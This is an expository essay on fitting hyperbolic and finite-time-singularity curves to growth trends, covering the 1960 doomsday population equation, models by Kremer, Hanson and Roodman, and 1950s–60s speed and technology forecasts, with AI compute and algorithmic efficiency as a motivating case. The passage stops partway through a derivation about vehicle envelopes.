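# Hyperbolic and finite-time extrapolation of compute and algorithmic-efficiency trends

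## Exponential growth, faster growth, and growth that reaches infinity at a fixed date

To forecast by trend extrapolation, an analyst fits a curve to past measurements and extends it into the future. Tsai, Berleant and colleagues (2023) point out in *Quantitative Technology Forecasting*, a review of the method, that its success depends on the choice of curve. Technology forecasters usually choose an exponential, which rises by the same percentage every year. Since the 1950s, some forecasters have preferred curves whose percentage growth rate keeps rising, including curves that reach infinity on a calculable date. The best known of these, a 1960 equation for world population, reaches infinity on 13 November 2026.

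A rising growth rate in computing power or in the efficiency of AI algorithms is not enough to justify a curve that reaches infinity at a fixed date, because many curves accelerate forever and never reach infinity. Much of the difficulty in justifying such a curve is telling the two kinds apart with limited data.

### The growth equation

Write A for the quantity that grows and dA/dt for the amount it gains per year. The standard model of growth that feeds on itself makes the gain a power of the current level:

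dA/dt = kA^p

The constant k sets the speed of growth, and the exponent p sets how strongly A feeds back into its own growth. If p = 1, doubling A doubles the yearly gain, so the percentage growth rate stays constant. If p = 2, doubling A quadruples the yearly gain, so the percentage growth rate doubles. Papers differ only in how they write the exponent: it is r in Toby Ord's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), φ in Sandberg's *An overview of models of technological singularity* (2010), and 1 + δ in Johansen and Sornette's *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population, economic and financial indices* (2001).

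When p = 0, A grows linearly, by the same amount each year. When p is between 0 and 1, A grows faster than linearly but slower than exponentially. When p = 1, A grows exponentially as A(t) = A₀e^(kt), where A₀ is the starting level, and the doubling time is constant.

Above 1 the behaviour is different in kind. Collecting A on one side gives A^(−p) dA = k dt, and adding up both sides from the start to time t gives

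(A₀^(1−p) − A^(1−p)) / (p − 1) = kt

As A grows without limit, A^(1−p) shrinks to zero, because 1 − p is negative. The left side therefore approaches a finite value, and the time needed to climb to infinity is finite too:

t* = A₀^(1−p) / (k(p − 1))

Solving for A gives A = C/(t* − t)^m, where C is a constant and m = 1/(p − 1). This is hyperbolic growth, and t* is its finite-time singularity. "Singularity" here refers only to a property of the equation, not to machines or minds.

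With A₀ = 1, k = 0.1 a year and p = 2, the curve is 1/(1 − 0.1t), and it reaches infinity at t* = 10 years. The first doubling takes 5 years, the second 2.5 and the third 1.25. Each doubling takes half the remaining time, so infinitely many fit into the 10 years. The table compares this curve with an exponential that starts at the same level and the same 10 percent rate, and with a hyperbola that has much weaker feedback.

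| Year | Exponential (p = 1) | Hyperbola (p = 1.1) | Hyperbola (p = 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.11 | 1.11 | 1.11 |
| 5 | 1.65 | 1.67 | 2.0 |
| 9 | 2.46 | 2.57 | 10 |
| 10 | 2.72 | 2.87 | infinite |
| Date of infinity | none | year 100 | year 10 |

The curves are hard to tell apart using early data. They are even harder to tell apart in practice than the table suggests, because a forecaster would fit the exponential to the data instead of fixing it at the starting growth rate. An exponential that doubles in five years stays within about 6 percent of the p = 2 hyperbola over that period. Five years later, the exponential reaches 4 and the hyperbola reaches infinity.

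The date also depends heavily on p. If growth starts at 10 percent a year, the curve reaches infinity in 10 years when p is 2, in 20 years when p is 1.5 and in 100 years when p is 1.1. Yet after nine years, the curve with p = 1.1 is only about 4 percent above the exponential. An analyst who knows only that p is somewhat above 1 therefore can't usefully estimate the date. Johansen and Sornette had this problem when they fitted such curves to long series of population and economic data. Many different solutions fitted almost equally well, with typical errors that differed by a few percent at most.

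### Acceleration without a date of infinity

Growth is superexponential when its percentage rate keeps rising, so that doubling times shrink. Such growth does not always lead to a singularity, where A reaches infinity at a fixed date. It does under the equation dA/dt = kA^p, where every superexponential curve is also hyperbolic, but Ord shows that this is a by-product of using a power of A. If kA^p is replaced with any positive function f(A), growing by a small step dA takes time dA/f(A), so growing from A₀ to infinity takes the integral of 1/f(A) over that range. A singularity exists only if that integral is finite.

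For f(A) = A log A, the integral is infinite, even though this function rises faster than A. A then grows as a double exponential, so its percentage growth rate rises exponentially, but A is still finite at every date. Ord also gives a simpler example, in which some measure of AI grows by 10 percent in one month, 20 percent in the next, 30 percent in the one after, and so on. This growth is superexponential, but A rises roughly as e^(0.05t²), with t in months, and stays finite at every date. A singularity is also impossible if each round of improvement takes some minimum time.

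In *Economic growth under transformative AI*, the economists Trammell and Korinek use "Type I growth explosion" for a growth rate that rises without bound over time, and "Type II" for output that becomes infinite in finite time.

A piecewise exponential, made of two or more exponentials joined at break dates, each with its own constant doubling time, can approximate all these curves over a limited period. If the later pieces are steeper, the series accelerates, but a forecast from it extends the last piece at its constant rate. A forecaster who treats a past speed-up as a single break will therefore predict a constant exponential growth rate from the same data that another forecaster extrapolates to a singularity.

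### What the curves measure

Two of the four quantities that recur in the dispute are price-performance and training compute. Price-performance is the amount of computation that an inflation-adjusted dollar buys. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI model, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). Training compute can grow faster than price-performance for years, even if chips don't improve, because developers can also spend more money.

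Algorithmic efficiency is how little compute a developer needs to reach a fixed level of performance, so a threefold gain cuts the compute needed to a third. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency relative to a base year. *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2022) gives the example of new methods that halve the compute needed for a given performance each year, which alone doubles effective compute every 12 months. If a developer also quadruples training compute over that year, effective compute grows eightfold.

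Multiplying two exponentials yields another exponential. If training compute doubled every six months and algorithmic efficiency every twelve, effective compute, which is their product, would keep doubling every four months. Hyperbolic growth therefore requires at least one of the trends to speed up. The usual proposed cause is feedback, in which better AI does the research that makes AI better.

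Effective compute is the least reliable of the four measures. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) reports that efficiency gains differ greatly with the scale of compute, so a single multiplier may not hold for both small and large models. Ord adds that even unlimited effective compute might leave AI systems weak at tasks that lack a clean procedure for grading results. In that case, a singularity in effective compute would not imply one in general ability.

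Whether progress counts as exponential also depends partly on the choice of units. Chess programs improve roughly linearly in Elo rating, the usual measure of playing strength. But Elo is a logarithm of the odds of winning, so the same progress is exponential when measured in odds, as Ord notes. Switching to a logarithmic scale does not change the date at which a quantity reaches infinity, because if the quantity grows without bound as time approaches t*, so does its logarithm.

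### How analysts compare the curves

The simplest check is a plot with a logarithmic vertical axis, on which equal distances stand for equal multiples. Exponential growth is a straight line on this plot, and superexponential growth bends upward. The bend shows acceleration but doesn't identify its cause. The sum of a slow-growing part and a fast-growing part also bends upward for a while, even if neither part involves feedback. To look for a hyperbola, an analyst can plot the logarithm of A against the logarithm of the time left before t*, which turns a hyperbola into a straight line, but the analyst must first choose t*. When Johansen and Sornette drew this plot for world population with t* set at 2030, 2040 and 2050, all three versions captured the recent acceleration. The later dates fit the recent data better and the early data somewhat worse.

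Formal tests start from the likelihood, the probability (strictly, the probability density) that a fitted model assigns to the observed data. A curve that contains a simpler one as a special case always achieves at least as high a likelihood, so a likelihood-ratio test checks whether the improvement is larger than chance would normally produce. At the conventional 5 percent level, one extra parameter has to raise the log-likelihood by about 1.9. The test suits comparing an exponential with a hyperbola with adjustable p, since setting p = 1 gives the exponential.

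It does not suit a hyperbola against a double exponential, because neither contains the other. For such pairs analysts often use the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which charges for every parameter:

BIC = (number of parameters) × ln(number of data points) − 2 × ln(likelihood)

A lower score is better. With 30 data points, each parameter adds 3.4 to the score, so an extra parameter improves the score only if it raises the log-likelihood by more than 1.7. The criterion ranks curves but doesn't prove that any of them is right, and small differences in score mean little. Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2011), in *Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology*, applied both tools to long records of computing and communications hardware. They warn against choosing a curve by its fit alone, because their candidate curves were close together across the data but diverged widely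 beyond it.

A test for a break in trend compares one straight line on the logarithmic plot with two lines that meet at a break date. A person who picks the segments by eye can find whatever pattern he likes. Nagy and colleagues quote the investor Steve Jurvetson's remark that "one can tell any choice of stories from the selection of segments", and they instead estimate the break date from the data. But a computer that searches every possible date for the largest break will find a fairly large one even in noise, so the ordinary threshold for significance is too lenient.

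All these methods use the same data to fit a curve and to test it. An out-of-sample test fits the curve to early data only and checks it against later data. Roodman (2020), in *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, did this with estimates of gross world product, the value of everything the world economy produces in a year, going back to 10,000 BCE. His model allows for accelerating growth and random shocks. When fitted to the whole record, it fits well, with actual output mostly between the 40th and 60th percentiles of the simulated histories. Roodman then fitted the model only to data up to 1700 and simulated the following years. Actual output in 1820 fell at the 95th percentile. When he repeated this for later dates, output in 1870 and 1913 was also above the 90th percentile, and output since 1990 was at low percentiles. If the model were correct, the actual values would be spread evenly across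 the percentiles. Growth during the industrial revolution was faster than the earlier acceleration implied, and recent growth has been slower than the model predicted.

Researchers disagree about whether AI capabilities are growing exponentially, and in-sample fitting cannot settle the dispute. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026) fits an S-shaped curve, which starts like an exponential and then levels off, to the length of task that 15 leading models could complete. Other researchers had presented the same series as exponential. The fitted curve's turning point is in June 2025, and its mean squared error is 27, against 340 for the exponential. This comparison favours the S-shaped curve, because Ge and colleagues fitted it to minimise that error, whereas the exponential came from a fit to logarithms. Both errors were also calculated on the data used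 to fit the curves. Ge and colleagues say that data alone cannot rule out either curve, and they call continued exponential growth plausible. Their newest model dates from November 2025, so later models provide the out-of-sample test.

### What a date of infinity claims

Hardly anyone who fits a hyperbola expects the quantity to become infinite. Sandberg lists literally infinite progress among nine meanings of "technological singularity" and says that few people, if any, find it plausible. Johansen and Sornette call singularities "mathematical idealisations of natural phenomena" that foreshadow a change of regime. On this reading, something left out of the equation must take over before the date t*.

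Some economists reject the equation because it reaches infinity at a fixed date. According to Roodman, Robert Solow, whose model of steady growth is standard in economics, joked that it is one thing for a quantity to exceed any bound eventually and quite another for it to do so "before Christmas". Sandberg describes growth theorists who choose their equations so that knowledge cannot become infinite in finite time. He objects that a simplified model can describe the present or the near future without holding for all time. This seems right, and it applies to exponential models too, since they also run into limits.

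A hyperbola that fails before t* can still fit a wide range of growth. In the worked example, A reaches 10 after nine years, 100 after 9.9 and 1,000 after 9.99. If a ceiling stopped growth somewhere above 1,000, the curve would be wrong only in the last days of the decade, after fitting a thousandfold rise. Ord argues that a hyperbolic model of AI may likewise fit for a short time yet span a very wide range of capability, and that it counts as a success if it predicts that range better than equally simple alternatives such as an exponential.

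If a forecaster expects a hyperbolic curve to break down before it reaches infinity but does not say in advance how far it should hold, they can blame any miss on the breakdown. The forecast can be tested only between the last data point and the breakdown, where the hyperbola has to predict new measurements better than an exponential does.

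## The 1960 population equation that reached infinity on 13 November 2026

In November 1960 the journal *Science* printed a hyperbolic equation for world population that reached infinity 66 years later, on a date that has now passed. The case is useful because the whole forecast can be checked. The data, the curve and the supposed feedback are all in print, and we can compare them with six decades of later population figures.

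### The data and the curve

Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), in *Doomsday*, collected 24 estimates of world population, running from the time of Christ to the late 1950s. All three worked in the electrical engineering department of the University of Illinois. They fitted this curve by least squares:

N = 1.79 × 10^11 / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

N is the number of people and t is the year. In the growth equation dA/dt = kA^p, the exponent p is about 2.01, so the yearly gain rises roughly with the square of the population. The data determined all three constants in the population equation: the numerator, the exponent and the date. The population estimates typically deviated from the curve by about 7 percent, which is small for figures that span two thousand years.

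The equation's fitted date was 2026.87, and 0.87 of the way through 2026 is 13 November, a Friday and von Foerster's birthday. But the fitted date had a margin of error of 5.5 years either way, so the paper's statistics support a range from 2021 to 2032 rather than a particular day.

On this curve, each doubling takes about half the time left before the singularity, so in 1960 the doubling time was 33 years. The paper prints the fraction as 0.445, but its formula gives 0.50. The three authors considered the extrapolation modest because it extended only 4 percent beyond the period their data covered. But the curve doubles a little under five times between the time of Christ and 1958, and infinitely many times in the 69 years between then and the singularity.

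Von Foerster and colleagues also argued that the equation would have worked in earlier centuries. With the population figures of his day, they wrote, Charlemagne could have predicted the date to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. This was not a true out-of-sample test, because they judged those predictions against 2026, which was itself a fitted value. A fairer test would compare Napoleon's forecast for 1958 with the actual population that year, about 2.9 billion. If he had the other constants right, he would have forecast 4.8 billion with a date 30 years too early, or 1.9 billion with a date 30 years too late.

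### Cooperation as the feedback

Biologists usually assume that a population grows more slowly as it gets more crowded. In the simplest model, the growth rate falls linearly as the population rises, which produces the S-shaped logistic curve. This model describes fruit flies in milk bottles and bacteria in dishes fairly well, but it had a poor record for people. *Ecology of the Anthropocene signals hope for consciously managing the planetary ecosystem* recounts how the biologist Raymond Pearl and others predicted a series of ceilings for the human population, which exceeded each one.

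Von Foerster and colleagues reversed the assumption. Each extra fly is one more competitor for food because flies can't coordinate, but people can communicate and form coalitions. In game theory terms, a population that does this well enough behaves like a single player whose only opponent is nature. Adding people then makes the coalition more capable, which reduces environmental hazards and improves living conditions. The growth rate per person should therefore rise with population.

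They wrote this as a = a₀N^(1/k), where a is the growth rate per person (births minus deaths) and k is a constant to be estimated. They introduced the dependence as weak, but at the fitted value of k, 0.99, the growth rate is almost exactly proportional to population, and every additional billion people adds about 0.55 percentage points to it.

The paper accounts for technology with a principle it calls "adequate technology". The population had stayed close to the curve through several technological revolutions over two thousand years. The authors concluded that people had always found a way to feed themselves and would do so for at least three more generations.

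The paper contains no measurements of cooperation or technology. Its only evidence for the feedback is the shape of the population curve, which other causes could also produce. In the 1950s, for instance, medicine and public health were quickly lowering death rates in countries where birth rates were still high. That speeds up growth for as long as the gap between the two rates widens, but it doesn't require growth to speed up again when the population next doubles.

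### Objections in the 1960s

Time's *Doomsday in 2026 A.D* (1960) reported that von Foerster, who did not expect an infinite number of people, used the equation to draw attention to his point that a population growing at an accelerating rate must run into trouble. His remedy was a "peoplo-stat", a social mechanism to hold the population constant, for example through heavy taxes on families with more than two children. The paper calculated that this would require cutting the birth rate to about half its 1960 level.

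Demographers disliked the paper. The Week's *Why scientists in 1960s predicted world would end on Friday* (2026) recalls one objection, that the population's doubling time could shrink a great deal but not below the nine months of a pregnancy. The objection is correct and rules out the singularity, but it has little bearing on the forecast for earlier years, because the formula's doubling time stays above nine months until the spring of 2025.

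Birth rates set an earlier limit. The highest national birth rates on record are roughly 50 per thousand people a year, so even a population in which nobody died would grow by about 5 percent a year. The formula's growth rate passes 5 percent in 2007. Anyone could have calculated this in 1960 from biology alone, without predicting whether people would want smaller families. The calculation would have limited the formula to about 47 years, rather than leaving the time of its failure unspecified.

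Harold Dorn dismissed the forecast in *Science* in 1962. According to The Week, he expected events to prove it wrong faster than any forecast before it. Demographers instead divide a population by age, assume birth and death rates for each group, and carry the groups forward year by year. The United Nations used that method in 1958 to project about 6.3 billion people in 2000. The formula gives 7.0 billion for the same year, and the actual number was just under 6.2 billion.

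For a long time, though, the population exceeded the formula's prediction. Umpleby's *Papers on World Population* lists two checks published in *Science*: James Serrin's "Is Doomsday on Target?" (1975) and Umpleby's own "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule" (1987). The second title was accurate, since world population reached five billion in 1987, when the formula gave 4.7 billion. On this measure, the equation did better than Dorn, who had mocked it and predicted that it would quickly be refuted.

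### The forecast against the population

The table compares the 1960 formula's value at the middle of each year with United Nations estimates. It also shows an exponential that starts from the 1960 population and grows at 1.9 percent a year, the average rate of the 1950s. Populations are in billions. The last column gives the date at which the formula would have to reach infinity to match that year's estimate, with its other two constants unchanged.

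| Year | 1960 formula | Exponential at 1.9 percent | UN estimate | Date of infinity needed to match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1975 | 3.62 | 4.01 | 4.07 | 2021 |
| 1990 | 5.10 | 5.33 | 5.33 | 2025 |
| 2000 | 7.01 | 6.45 | 6.17 | 2030 |
| 2020 | 28.6 | 9.43 | 7.89 | 2043 |
| 2025 | 131 | 10.4 | 8.23 | 2047 |

In 1975 the population was 12 percent above the formula's value. By 2000 it was 12 percent below, and by 2020 the formula gave more than three and a half times the true number. NDTV's *The World Was Supposed To End Today* (2026), one of many news reports published on 13 November 2026, also gives the value of 131 billion for 2025. The forecast would still have failed if the singularity had been moved to 2032, the late end of its margin. With the other constants unchanged, the formula would have given 15 billion people for 2020.

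On 13 November 2026 the world had about 8.3 billion people. This figure adds growth of about 70 million a year to the United Nations estimate of 8.2 billion for 2024, cited in allAfrica's *In 1960, Scientists Predicted Doomsday for November 13, 2026*. In the same UN projections, the population peaks at about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s and then declines slightly.

The exponential is closer to the actual population in every row. It has an advantage because its growth rate comes from modern estimates for the 1950s, which are better than those available in 1960, and because it uses only the latest decade. An exponential fitted to all two thousand years would have been useless. Still, a forecaster who ignored the long record and continued the recent growth rate would have beaten the hyperbola both while the population was above the hyperbola's forecast and after it fell below.

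The actual population fell behind the formula's prediction in about 1993 or 1994, almost exactly halfway between publication and the predicted date. Willms (2010), in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, places the population still slightly ahead at the halfway point. When he added the data from 1960 onwards, the data no longer supported the model. He proposed S-shaped alternatives with five adjustable constants, which can follow both the acceleration and the slowdown. A curve with that many constants can easily fit past data, and the ceiling it predicts deserves the same suspicion as Pearl's.

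### Why the population left the curve

Population growth began to slow long before the population fell below the formula's prediction. IBTimes UK's *End of the World Today?* (2026) puts the peak growth rate at about 2.3 percent, in 1963, when the formula implied only 1.6 percent. This is why the population stayed above the prediction for so long. The actual rate then declined while the formula's rate kept rising, and they crossed in the mid-1970s at about 1.9 percent. By 2000 the formula required growth of nearly 4 percent a year, while the actual rate was about 1.3 percent.

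Serrin's 1975 check therefore came at about the time when the population was furthest above the formula's prediction, twelve years after growth had begun to slow. Totals respond slowly because they include all the growth of earlier decades. A test of the growth rate would have exposed the problem about twenty years before a test of the total did. It would also have been more direct, because the theory was about growth rates.

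Population growth slowed because births fell, not because of the famine and overcrowding that critics of population growth had expected. *Modeling the Pre-Industrial Roots of Modern Super-Exponential Population Growth*, a 2014 paper, argues that violence, poverty and disease seem not to have checked global growth at all, and that only a widening decline in fertility has begun to slow it. IBTimes UK's *End of the World Prediction* lists the usual explanations for smaller families, including easier access to contraception, women's education and employment, and the move to cities.

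The global birth rate is now slightly less than half what it was in 1960, The Week notes. Von Foerster and colleagues had said a reduction of this size would stop growth, but the population is still growing, partly because death rates have also fallen and partly because earlier growth left many people of childbearing age. The birth rate fell mostly through the choices of individual families rather than the deliberate control mechanism they had imagined.

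### Kremer: more people, more ideas

The feedback in the formula may have been real even though the formula failed after 1990. The economist Michael Kremer worked out a mechanism for it in *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993), and his version also explains why the acceleration could end.

Kremer starts with an economy that has a fixed amount of land. Output is AP^α, where A is the level of technology, P is the population and α is a number between 0 and 1. Because α is below 1, each extra worker on the same land adds less than the one before, and output per person, AP^(α−1), falls as the population grows. Following Malthus, Kremer assumes that a population expands whenever output per person is above a subsistence level y and shrinks whenever it is below. The population therefore settles at

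P = (A/y)^(1/(1−α))

Better technology allows a larger population but does not raise income per person. The percentage growth rate of population, P, is then the growth rate of technology, A, divided by 1 − α.

His second assumption concerns invention. Each person has the same small chance of having a useful idea, and everybody can use an idea once somebody has had it. Twice as many people produce ideas twice as fast, so the growth rate of A is gP, where g is a constant. Putting the two assumptions together gives

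population growth rate = gP/(1 − α)

The growth rate is proportional to population, as in the 1960 equation with its exponent rounded to p = 2. The mechanism is easier to examine than a coalition against nature because its two halves can be tested separately.

Kremer compared population growth rates with population levels from one million BCE to 1990. Until the last few decades of that record, the growth rate rose roughly in proportion to population, by about half a percentage point for each billion people. This is close to the 0.55 points implied by the 1960 fit, but the agreement is weaker support than it seems because both results use overlapping historical estimates and depend mostly on data from the last two centuries.

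His other test relies less on the exact shape of a curve. When the last ice age ended, rising seas cut off the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and small Flinders Island from the connected landmass of Europe, Asia and Africa. If people everywhere began with similar technology, the larger regions should have developed faster because they could hold more people. By about 1500, Europe, Asia and Africa were the most densely populated and technically advanced, followed by the Americas, then Australia, then Tasmania. The people of Flinders Island had died out thousands of years earlier. This ranking supports the claim that larger populations generate more ideas. But the comparison covers only five regions, which also differed in climate, crops and animals, so it can't establish how strong the effect is, and hyperbolic growth depends on that strength.

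The feedback requires that more people produce more technology and that better technology increase the population. Kremer extended his model to allow for the modern decline in births. When technology improves faster than the population can grow, incomes rise above subsistence, and beyond some income people have fewer children. Technology's effect on population then weakens and eventually reverses. Ideas may keep accumulating, but they no longer add the inventors on whom the acceleration relied.

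This is why two thousand years of data could fit the equation and still mislead. For nearly all of that time, no large society was rich enough to show how people would respond to higher incomes. The estimates therefore contained no information about the response that mattered most after 1963, and a closer fit would not have added any.

### Hanson: a few exponentials in a row

In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (2000), Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, instead found that a combination of three exponentials is a good fit for estimates of world output reaching back two million years. Output doubled roughly every 250,000 years when people lived by hunting, every thousand years under farming, and every fifteen years under modern industry.

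In Hanson's model, the growth rate is constant within each mode and rises only during the transitions, as the new way of living takes over from the old one. The model needs no feedback from the size of the economy to its growth rate. It has more adjustable constants than the hyperbola, at least a growth rate and a starting level for every mode, which makes it easier to fit to past data.

The two readings differ most in their forecasts. In the hyperbola, the growth rate rises continuously towards a particular date, whereas in Hanson's model industrial growth continues at a constant rate until a new mode arrives. Each of his modes multiplied output by a few hundred and grew about a hundred times faster than the one before it. Based on two transitions between modes, he suggested that another mode might appear within a century, with a doubling time measured in days, though he called this suggestion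 weak.

Hanson's growth modes and the hyperbola are more alike in the long run than they first appear. If each mode multiplies output by the same factor and grows a hundred times faster than the last, it lasts a hundredth as long. The lengths of the modes then add up to a finite total, so an endless sequence of them would also take output to infinity by a fixed date. The two models differ in whether growth speeds up gradually or in jumps, and in whether the present growth rate can be used to predict when the next speed-up will come.

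### Roodman's model and the slowdown since 1970

Roodman returned to continuous acceleration, but measured output instead of population. Because his model includes random shocks, one set of estimated constants generates many possible histories, which reach infinity at different times. The model therefore gives a probability distribution for the date, with a median of 2047 when the whole record from 10,000 BCE is included.

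Output is better suited than population to hyperbolic extrapolation. When families have fewer children, the population may stop growing while machines and knowledge continue to accumulate, so hyperbolic growth in output could in principle continue after the fall in births that ended it in population. This hasn't happened so far. In hyperbolic growth, a larger economy grows faster, but world output growth slowed from nearly 5 percent a year between 1950 and 1973 to about 3 percent a year over the following decades.

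Random shocks could explain a few slow years, but half a century of them is harder to explain this way. Roodman's model treats each shock as independent of earlier ones, and independent shocks tend to cancel out over long periods. Yet in his own tests, output has stayed at low percentiles since 1990. Decades of errors in the same direction suggest that the equation omits something persistent, and the fall in births is an obvious candidate.

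The 2047 estimate includes this slow period, but only as a few data points among many. A forecaster who gives most weight to the twelve-thousand-year pattern will treat the years since 1970 as a pause. If the decline in births has permanently weakened the second of Kremer's two links, those years are the better guide, and the earlier record describes a process that has ended. Refitting the curve cannot show which view is right. That depends on whether something other than population growth can supply the additional research.

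### Garfinkel's objection

Ben Garfinkel, then a researcher at Oxford, questioned the pattern itself in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020). If the growth rate rose gradually between the invention of farming and the industrial revolution, that favours a hyperbola. If it stayed roughly level and then jumped, that favours Hanson's handful of exponential phases. Garfinkel argued that the figures for this period are too poor to tell which happened. Historians reconstruct early population figures from scattered evidence and a good deal of guesswork, and a growth rate calculated from two such estimates is less certain than either estimate.

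The US Census Bureau's collection of historical estimates gives between about 170 and 400 million people for the year 1, and between about 254 and 345 million for the year 1000. The population might therefore have doubled over the first millennium or shrunk by a third. From 1000 to 1500, the estimates allow growth of between 0.04 and 0.15 percent a year. The 1960 hyperbola implies 0.13 percent for that period and an exponential that doubles every thousand years implies 0.07, so both are consistent with the estimates.

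The range for the year 1 also casts doubt on the original fit. The 1960 formula gives 95 million people for that year, little more than half the lowest of these estimates. Its small average error was measured against the 24 figures that von Foerster and colleagues had found in the literature, and the margins they calculated did not allow for errors in those figures.

*Global population*, a 2024 analysis covering the end of the last ice age to 2023, finds that growth sped up and slowed down repeatedly. It identifies the fall of the Roman Empire as one of the turning points. Such fluctuations are compatible with a hyperbola disturbed by shocks, which is the kind of process Roodman models, but also with several separate phases of growth.

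Roodman accepts that the early figures are rough but argues that errors in them can't explain such a large acceleration. World output has risen by several orders of magnitude since the beginning of farming, mostly in the last few centuries, so doubling or halving an ancient estimate changes the overall pattern very little. His model is also simpler than a sequence of phases, because it covers the whole record with one equation and random shocks, while the phases leave the timing of each jump unexplained.

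This reply works against anyone who doubts that growth sped up over the long run. Garfinkel's objection is narrower. A few exponential phases, each faster than the last, would also make growth speed up, and the errors that hardly affect the total rise are large enough to hide whether it was gradual or came in jumps. A single equation is worth trying first because it is simple, but it still has to predict, and Roodman's does badly on the decades since 1970, the best measured part of the record.

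## Curves of technical progress drawn to infinity, 1953–1975

In 1953, seven years before the population equation appeared, members of the US Air Force Office of Scientific Research plotted a similar curve for the top speed of vehicles, according to Stine's 1961 essay *How to Think a Science Fiction Story*. They forecast that a vehicle would reach orbital speed late in 1957, and Sputnik did so on 4 October 1957. Stine extended the curve and concluded that people would be able to travel at nearly infinite speed by 1982.

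G. Harry Stine was a rocket engineer and science fiction writer. In 1961 he worked closely with Colonel William O. Davis, a former chief of the Air Force office, which is probably how he knew about the curve. His account is the main evidence for the 1953 forecast, and he wrote it after Sputnik had proved the forecast right.

### The speed curve

The curve starts with a person walking at 4 mph and running at 10 mph. From about 2000 BCE a rider could reach 30 mph. Stine gives ships 40 mph by 1800, which is too high, since the fastest clippers of the 1850s reached about 25 mph. Trains went from 10 mph in 1830 to 128 mph in 1905. Aircraft began at 30 mph in 1903, reached 500 mph in the late 1930s and passed the speed of sound in 1947. By the early 1950s they had reached twice that speed, and Stine saw their curve starting to flatten as rockets took over.

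Each type of vehicle therefore follows an S-shaped curve. Its speed rises steeply while engineers are working out the basic idea, then levels off near a practical limit. By then, a vehicle built on a different principle has begun to get faster. Forecasters call the outer curve an envelope, which MarketingProfs' *Envelope S-Curves*, a guide to forecasting methods, defines as the line that joins the tangents of the successive S-curves. The envelope of the speed data steepens even though each type of vehicle eventually stops improving.

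Stine noticed that the envelope still curved upward with speed on a logarithmic axis, which rules out a single exponential. He then plotted the time remaining on a logarithmic axis as well, and the envelope curved upward again. He took this to mean that progress was even faster than people believed. But the time remaining depends on a chosen end date, and a hyperbola that reaches infinity before that date also curves upward on such a plot, as does a series that jumps when a new vehicle arrives.

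The 1953 forecast was more accurate than a plain exponential extrapolation. The fastest piloted aircraft of that year reached 1,612 mph, and aircraft speeds had been growing about tenfold every 30 years. At that rate, a vehicle would have reached the orbital speed of 17,500 mph in about 1984. Stine recalls that science fiction writers, himself included, extended an exponential curve and expected space flight around 1975.

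Rocket development also gave a more ordinary reason to expect orbital speed soon. An American research rocket had already reached about 5,150 mph in 1949, and both superpowers wanted intercontinental missiles, which must reach about 15,000 mph. A rocket that can reach that speed needs only a little more to put a small satellite into orbit. The Soviet Union launched Sputnik on such a missile. The curve gave the right date because rockets were already on it and governments were paying to make them faster.

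People who knew about these programmes made good forecasts without a curve. An introduction printed with Stine's essay compares several forecasts. In early 1958 *Look* magazine pooled scientific opinion and expected no manned satellite before 1970. In January 1960, after asking its best-informed sources again, it predicted men in orbit by the end of 1961 and a landing on the Moon between 1967 and 1969. Both of the 1960 predictions were correct. In 1958 Stine himself guessed that the first man would reach orbit in 1967, which was six years too late.

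### Stine's dates against the record

Stine wrote that all trend curves were rising rapidly and would reach infinity before 2000. The table compares his main forecasts with what happened.

| Quantity | Stine's forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of manned vehicles | Nearly infinite by 1982 | Apollo 10 reached 24,791 mph in 1969 |
| Energy at one person's command | The Sun's whole output by 1981 | All humanity used about one 40-trillionth of it |
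| Length of life | No natural death for anyone born after 2000 | Global life expectancy is about 73 years |
| Circuits in a computer | Possibly four billion, his figure for the brain, by 1970 | Large computers passed four billion memory cells around 1985 |

Yuri Gagarin reached orbital speed in April 1961, the year Stine expected. Eight years later the crew of Apollo 10 returned from the Moon about 40 percent faster, and the growth stopped there. Artemis II, which carried astronauts around the Moon in 2026, could hardly change the record, because Earth's gravity accelerates any capsule falling back from the Moon to about 25,000 mph, and two such flights differ by a percent or so at most. Uncrewed craft have gone much faster. NASA's Parker Solar Probe reached about 430,000 mph in 2024, mostly by falling towards the Sun, which is still less than a thousandth of the speed of light.

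The energy forecast was the furthest from reality. Stine illustrated the trend by comparing a feudal baron's serfs with the engine of a modern car, which delivers perhaps 150 kilowatts. For the energy one person controls to rise from that level to the output of the Sun in 20 years, it would have had to double every three and a half months. He also thought controlled fusion had very probably already worked in the laboratory and would be commercial within years, but no commercial fusion plant operates yet.

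The forecast about lifespans has failed if read literally, because many people born after 2000 have already died of disease. A more generous reading is that medicine would by then be postponing death faster than people aged, which requires remaining life expectancy to rise by at least a year every year. Since the early 1960s, global life expectancy at birth has risen by about four months a year, and much of that gain came from saving children rather than extending old age.

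Stine's most accurate forecast was about computer circuits. The largest machines of 1970 had tens of millions of memory cells, about a hundredth of what he expected, and the Cray-2 supercomputer of 1985 had about 17 billion. A delay of 15 years is small compared with his other errors, and he had said only that engineers "may have achieved" the number by 1970. His figure for the brain was too low, since neuroscientists now count about 86 billion neurons. The forecast was also for a finite number of components, and manufacturers kept making components smaller and cheaper through a series of technologies described in a later section.

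Stine thought the curves supported one another. He criticised writers who imagined one technology advancing rapidly while everything else stood still, and he dismissed the idea that famine or birth control would stop population growth, because the other curves were rising too. But he had extended every curve by assuming that past acceleration would continue, so their agreement added no independent evidence.

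He also argued that forecasters had always been too cautious. He wrote that scientists in 1930 had expected no controlled nuclear reaction before 2000, yet the first came in the early 1940s. Such examples are easy to collect because people remember breakthroughs that arrived early. His own forecast of commercial fusion was too optimistic.

### Why the envelope needs new vehicles on a schedule

An envelope can rise forever without reaching infinity. Whether it does depends on when the new vehicles arrive, which a simple model makes clear.

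Suppose each new type of vehicle multiplies the top speed by R. The first takes d years to arrive, and each later one takes a fraction q of the previous wait. If q is below 1, the waits add up to a finite total:

d + dq + dq² + … = d/(1 − q)

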